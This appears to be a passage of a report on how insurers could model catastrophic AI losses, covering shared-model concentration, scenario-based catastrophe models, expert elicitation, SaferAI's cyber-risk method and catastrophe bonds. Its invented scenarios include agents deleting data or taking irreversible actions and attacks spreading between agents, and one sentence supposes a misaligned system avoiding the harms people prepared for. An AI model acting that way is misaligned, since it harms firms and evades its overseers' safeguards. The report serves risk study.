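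Providers can also limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few customers first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This works well for faults that show up quickly but poorly for those that go unnoticed. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes a benefit of shared models that is missing from the 1,000-firm example: when the provider fixes a fault, every customer who adopts the new version benefits. Sharing a model may therefore make ordinary failures rarer, even though it makes joint failures larger.

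Policy terms can limit what insurers pay. Cyber policies commonly cover an interruption only after a waiting period of several hours, and many set a lower limit for failures at a supplier. CyberCube estimated insured losses from Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, which lasted most of a day, at only $38 million to $581 million. If each of the 1,000 firms had a limit of $250,000 for a provider's failure, the shock would cost the insurer $200 million instead of $800 million. Munich Re's cover for AI performance has a limit for each guarantee, and regular reports from its clients could reveal a cluster of failures early, according to Leung and colleagues. Some insurers exclude such failures.

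These terms protect the insurer without reducing the harm. In the last example, the firms would bear the other $600 million.

Leung and colleagues also say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at an AI provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. CrowdStrike's failure came close to this for ordinary software. It gives some reason to think insurers could handle a day-long AI outage, but is weaker evidence that they could handle a failure in which thousands of agents take harmful, irreversible actions.

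### Finding concentration before a loss

An insurer can work out in advance how many clients a shock could hit. It can ask each client which AI products it uses, and trace each product to the model, cloud region and software it depends on. The Zurich report recommends that firms map these dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. With invented answers from the 1,000 firms, the result might look like this.

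| Shared component | Firms that depend on the most common one | Loss if all of them claimed $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI product | 120 | $120 million |
| Underlying model | 400 | $400 million |
| Cloud region | 550 | $550 million |
| Software that connects agents to tools | 800 | $800 million |

An insurer that looked only at the first row would think its clients were well spread out. Clients may not know the answers for the lower rows, and vendors can change models without telling them. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers work with the model providers to track policyholders' use. They also suggest that Lloyd's of London track exposure across its whole market, since no single insurer can see that 20 others depend on the same model.

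The number of firms that depend on a model gives the largest possible shock if it fails. To estimate how much of that shock would turn into losses, an insurer also needs to know what each firm uses the model for, whether the firm's AI agents can move money or delete data without approval, how quickly the firm receives new versions, and how long it could work without the model. If a firm claims to have a backup, the insurer should require it to switch to that backup in a test. If all clients have the same backup provider, they could overload it by switching at once.

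Testing can also measure joint errors in advance. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of 100,000 test tasks. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about ten of the same tasks. If both fail on 300, then when one fails, the other has a 30% chance of failing too, and the second system is a much weaker backup than it seems. A test like this takes days and produces more joint failures than decades of claims. But if the analyst assumes that extreme errors overlap as much as ordinary ones, the test has the same weakness as the Gaussian copula.

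Exposure data could show the insurer that one component's failure would reach 800 of its 1,000 clients, but not that the failure has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. To estimate that chance, the insurer needs evidence about the component itself, such as how often its maker has had to withdraw an update, how many customers each bad update reached, and what stopped it from reaching the rest.

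## Catastrophe models built from scenarios

American property insurers once had the same difficulty with hurricanes. Until the early 1990s, most priced hurricane cover from their own past claims, averaged over a few decades. But a storm with a 100-year return period has a 74% chance of not appearing in a 30-year record. Few strong hurricanes hit Florida in the 1970s and 1980s, while developers filled its coast with new houses, so the claims came from a quiet period when the state had far fewer houses to damage.

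Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours Applied Insurance Research, a small firm that simulated storms on computers, told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, about three times the cost of the most expensive previous hurricane. Many insurers did not believe the estimate. Insurers eventually paid about $15.5 billion, and about a dozen of them failed. Over the next few years, simulation replaced past claims as the industry's usual way of estimating hurricane risk.

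A catastrophe model starts from a long list of storms that could happen, each with a path, a strength and a yearly rate. The modeller adds the location, construction and value of every insured building. Damage curves, which come from engineering and old claims, convert the wind speed at each building into the share of its value lost. The model then applies the deductibles and limits in the policies. An insurer can run the winds of the hurricane that struck Miami in 1926 over today's buildings to estimate what that storm would cost now, which it cannot work out from recent claims.

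### A small model of AI losses

The same structure works for the 1,000 firms in the previous section. All the numbers here are invented.

| Event | Yearly rate | Firms hit | Damage per firm | Total harm | Share insured | Insured loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-long outage at an AI provider | 0.2 | 400 | $100,000 | $40 million | 25% | $10 million |
| Faulty update makes agents delete data | 0.02 | 300 | $1 million | $300 million | 50% | $150 million |
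| Attack spreads between connected agents | 0.01 | 800 | $1.5 million | $1.2 billion | 50% | $600 million |
| AI-assisted attack on the power grid | 0.001 | 1,000 | $10 million | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |

To find the chance of a loss of at least a given size, the insurer adds up the rates of all events that large. If events arrive independently,

chance in a year = 1 − e^(−combined rate)

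| Insured loss of at least | Combined yearly rate | Chance in a year | Return period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 0.231 | 20.6% | 4 years |
| $150 million | 0.031 | 3.1% | 32 years |
| $600 million | 0.011 | 1.1% | 91 years |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The third column, plotted as a graph, is an exceedance curve. A commercial model uses tens of thousands of events and gives each one a range of losses, so its curve is smooth.

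In this example the 1-in-200-year loss is $600 million. It would be $150 million if the spreading attack had a yearly rate of 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the insurer's records are too short to distinguish the two rates. The curve also depends on who bears the loss. Multiplying rates by losses gives average harm of $36 million a year, of which the insurer pays $12 million. The grid attack accounts for 28% of the harm but only 8% of the insurer's cost, so people building a model for insurers may give little attention to the event that matters most to a government.

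### Where claims data enter

Claims can supply much of the damage data. They show how long firms stop work when a system fails, what each lost day costs, and how much of that cost policies cover. A survey of clients' AI suppliers, like the one in the previous section, can supply one insurer's exposure data, but nobody yet keeps such data systematically for AI in general. Trout and colleagues list what is missing, including the share of agents that depend on the same few model providers, cloud companies and data sources, and the volume of traffic between agents.

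Claims from isolated accidents may understate the damage in a large event. After a hurricane, thousands of owners need roofers in the same month, and modellers call the resulting rise in prices demand surge. Similarly, a firm that loses its data on an ordinary day can hire a recovery team the next morning, but if 300 firms lose theirs in one night, some will wait for weeks.

Suppose new claims show that an outage costs each firm $200,000, twice the earlier estimate. The insurer's average yearly cost rises from $12 million to $14 million, but its 1-in-200-year loss stays at $600 million. Better claims data also do little to improve estimates of how often events happen. Only outages are frequent enough for an insurer to check their estimated rate against a decade of records. The rates of the other three events have to be estimated in other ways, such as by analysing near misses or asking experts.

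### What the rates rest on

| Part of the model | Hurricanes | Terrorism | Cyberattacks | Catastrophic AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rates | More than a century of storms, and atmospheric physics | Judgement about attackers' aims and means | Many small attacks, few large ones, and judgement | Judgement, with tests and near misses as indirect evidence |
| Exposure | Insured buildings and their construction | Buildings and the people in them | Partial maps of shared software and cloud services | Mostly unmapped |
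| Damage | Engineering and many claims | Physics of explosions, and past attacks | Claims for outages, ransoms and stolen data | Analogues such as cloud outages |

Even hurricane models can leave out an important source of loss. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, modelling firms first estimated insured losses of at most about $26 billion, but insurers eventually paid about $41 billion. The early estimates largely omitted the failure of New Orleans' levees.

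Unlike hurricanes, attackers may respond to defences, so guarding one target can raise the rate of attacks on another. Criminals also change their methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both lock and steal victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. They warn that data more than a year old may no longer describe the threat.

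Expert judgement also varies in quality between AI risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts on AI-assisted hacking can draw on decades of breach reports and catalogued software flaws, while experts on biological attacks must mostly reason about events that have not occurred. The paper recommends that panels include both biosecurity researchers and specialists in biological weapons, who can judge whether a scenario is realistic.

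### Terrorism and cyber models against real events

Modelling firms began selling terrorism models for the United States in 2002. No attack there since has come close to the cost of September 11, but that is a poor test of the attack rates in the models. By the rule of three, 24 years without such an attack are compatible with a rate as high as one every eight years. Smaller attacks have tested the financial part of the models more than the rates. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as terrorism under the law that shares such losses between insurers and the government, so a modeller could have predicted the damage correctly and still misjudged who would pay.

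Cyber models can be tested against more events. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread to companies around the world after Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It cost insurers about $3 billion, and by one industry estimate about 90% of that fell on property and other policies that insurers had not written with cyberattacks in mind. A model that counted only cyber policies would have missed most of the loss. Models of AI losses could miss claims in the same way while most AI cover remains "silent," meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses.

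Estimates made just after an event test the damage and exposure parts of a model more directly, because the analyst already knows the event has happened. Their ranges can still be wide. The top of CyberCube's range was nearly four times the bottom for the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, and 15 times the bottom for Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025. A forecast for next year would add uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

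### Dark Speculation

If event rates have to come from judgement, it matters who judges and how. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a procedure for AI. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a chemical attack on commuter trains that an AI model helped to plan. A separate group of underwriters estimates the probability of the catastrophe over a given period and the loss if it happened. The agency adds the result to its estimates from real events, publishes the total and writes another story, so each round adds an event that had not been imagined before.

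The paper represents losses as a jump process:

total change = slow trend + small fluctuations − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The Zs are catastrophic losses, which arrive according to the compound Poisson process described at the start of the report. Carpenter and colleagues use a separate process of this kind for each of three groups: observed, imagined and unimagined events. The procedure ignores the slow trend and estimates only the jumps, which it can do only for observed and imagined events.

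They then compare this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history and takes account of an imagined event only with probability π. On average, the second estimate is lower by

shortfall = (1 − π) × yearly rate × average loss

Suppose underwriters assign an imagined catastrophe a rate of 0.01 a year and a loss of $100 billion, so the average loss is $1 billion a year. If π is 20%, the analyst's estimate is $200 million a year, which is $800 million too low.

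But the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true average loss. If the true rate were 0.001, the average loss would be $100 million a year. The underwriters' figure would be $900 million too high, while the analyst who mostly ignored the scenario would be off by only $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but they assume that these errors average out to zero, which makes the estimate less precise but not biased. This assumption needs evidence most when nobody has seen the events being estimated. They acknowledge that there is no reality check without an actual catastrophe.

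The main protection against exaggeration is that the people who write the scenarios are separate from the underwriters who rate them. People who write disaster scenarios for a living may come to find them likely, but an underwriter who had no part in writing a scenario can give it a rate close to zero. The paper assumes, but does not show, that underwriters become more accurate as the scenarios become more extreme.

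A detailed scenario, such as an attack with a specific weapon on a specific train line one morning, helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but the probability of that exact attack is practically zero. Underwriters need the rate of all broadly similar attacks, and each has to decide which attacks count as similar. The paper leaves open how much detail is needed to judge severity and frequency.

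A further problem, specific to AI, is that a misaligned system might avoid the kinds of harm people had prepared for and cause another kind instead. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

### The terrorism data call

The precedent for the proposal is a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs under the terrorism insurance law Congress passed after September 11. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they would lose. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want a similar exercise for AI, report that all but small insurers have had to take part since 2017 and that at least 90% respond. The 2026 scenario combined an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism programme costs the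 government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

The exercise measures exposure well. Each insurer knows its own policies near the imaginary explosion, and adding up the insurers' answers gives a total that none of them could calculate alone. A similar exercise for AI could show how many policies would pay out if one model failed, including policies that don't mention AI.

It is a weaker precedent for estimating how often catastrophes happen, because insurers estimate their losses if the attack occurs, not its probability. Their answers would fill in the last column of the small model above but not the yearly rates. Having many participants also guards against only some errors. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit argue that including nearly all insurers makes the results more reliable, but they also mention that Moody's is developing a tool to sort the losses into the required categories.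 If hundreds of insurers come to use one company's software, a mistake in it will appear in hundreds of answers.

A scenario that traces an attack step by step shows where somebody could have stopped it, for instance by monitoring purchases of a chemical. Advice drawn from the scenario can be sound even if the estimated rate of such attacks is wrong by a factor of 100.

### Joining expert estimates to test results

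The research organisation SaferAI has tried to give judgement a firmer basis by tying it to tests of what models can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and the cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

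If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to about $51 million.

The researchers divided each attack into stages and used threat reports and past cases to estimate the four factors for attacks made without AI. They chose two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For tasks of increasing difficulty on these benchmarks, experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the task. A computer drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of expected damage.

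Only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, had a panel of human experts. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates by playing five different experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and those disagreements grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. They also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting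 figure.

In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more, but one model played all five roles, so their opinions were hardly independent.

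False precision changed some of the results. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained the AI tools available in 2025. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges these experts gave where the original ranges had been lopsided. Suppose an attack costs $1 million nine times in ten and $50 million one time in ten, for an average of $5.9 million. An expert who estimates "about $1 million" omits the rare large loss, which accounts for most of the expected damage.

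The output is also easy to misread as an exceedance curve. The methodology paper aims for statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y" in damage, but the cyber models' distributions describe uncertainty about average annual damage, not how damage varies from year to year. If all experts agreed that an event had a 1% yearly chance of costing $100 billion, the distribution would be a single spike at the average of $1 billion and would not show that a $100 billion year was possible. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tails separately in future and advise against using their current figures for decisions.

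The method does not work for an entirely new kind of attack, because the number of attackers without AI is zero and any percentage increase from zero is still zero. The researchers would need an absolute estimate of the number of attackers with AI, which benchmark scores do not provide.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of SaferAI's work, quotes a critic who suspects that asking experts to estimate the outcome directly would work better than modelling it step by step. Direct questions avoid a problem acknowledged in the reply, which is that some experts found a benchmark task irrelevant to the stage of the attack they had to assess. But two experts who give final answers of 1% and 10% may never learn why they differ, while a model with separate factors can show that they disagree about, say, the number of attackers. That seems a good reason to build such models even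 while their totals are unreliable.

### Errors that more experts cannot remove

Averaging experts' estimates cancels their errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and every expert estimates each factor 20% too low because they have all read the same reports. The product will be about one-ninth of the correct value, and adding more experts who have read those reports won't fix it.

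*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's answers between rounds and could revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities.

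That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not have a 95% chance of containing the true risk, and doubling the panel would narrow it without adding any evidence about AI. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Experts may also have had different events in mind. For example, one could have pictured $100 billion in business losses and another a million deaths.

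The figures cannot go directly into a catastrophe model as event rates either, because the risk categories overlap. An AI-designed weapon could count as a dangerous capability, as misuse, and as a result of companies racing one another. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The boundary between AI and other risks is also unclear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some respondents thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe, while others saw large risks that had little to do with it.

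Omitting a scenario can matter more than misestimating the listed ones. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 firms has estimated its four events perfectly but missed a fifth, with a yearly rate of 0.005 and an insured loss of $2 billion. The true 1-in-200-year loss is then $2 billion, not $600 million. The missing event could be a failure that arises when different companies' AI agents react to one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. No single component has to be faulty, so a list of components that might break would not include it. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

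With few catastrophes to check against, modellers can test only parts of their work. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and the damage stays flat, part of the model is wrong. Forecasters can also answer questions that will soon be resolved. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though it is debatable whether this counts because the models had already been released. A long series of clearer questions would show which forecasters to trust on ordinary events, though perhaps not on unprecedented ones.

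### Prices from bonds, engineering from mutuals

Investors who risk their own money might estimate catastrophe rates more carefully than survey respondents. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds that AI developers would issue. Investors would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred and would otherwise receive a yearly payment:

yearly payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

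The multiple is the investors' reward for uncertainty. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a payment of 10% to 14%. The 2% is their own estimate and not a market price. (Reti runs a company that quantifies AI risk.)

Working backwards from a bond's price to the expected loss is harder because nobody observes the multiple. A bond that paid 12% would imply an expected loss of 1.7% if the multiple were 6 and 4% if it were 2. Investors in hurricane bonds usually start from a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss, so the bonds' prices partly depend on the models. For AI, investors would also want a higher return because their technology shares would probably lose value on the same day as a disaster. Reti and Weil argue that unsold bonds would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but bonds might equally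 go unsold because buyers did not trust the definition of a disaster. Changes in price could be more informative. If one developer's bond suddenly became much more expensive than its rivals' under the same terms, investors would probably have learned something about that developer.

A mutual insurer could provide engineering information instead of a price. Trout and colleagues suggest one for developers of the most advanced models, citing nuclear power, where insurers invested in inspections and engineering staff. They say these insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to confirm this for the worst cases, but inspectors could check the condition of valves and operators' training before an accident. Members of an AI mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have reason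 to demand similar access to the others' test results and records of withdrawn updates and near misses.
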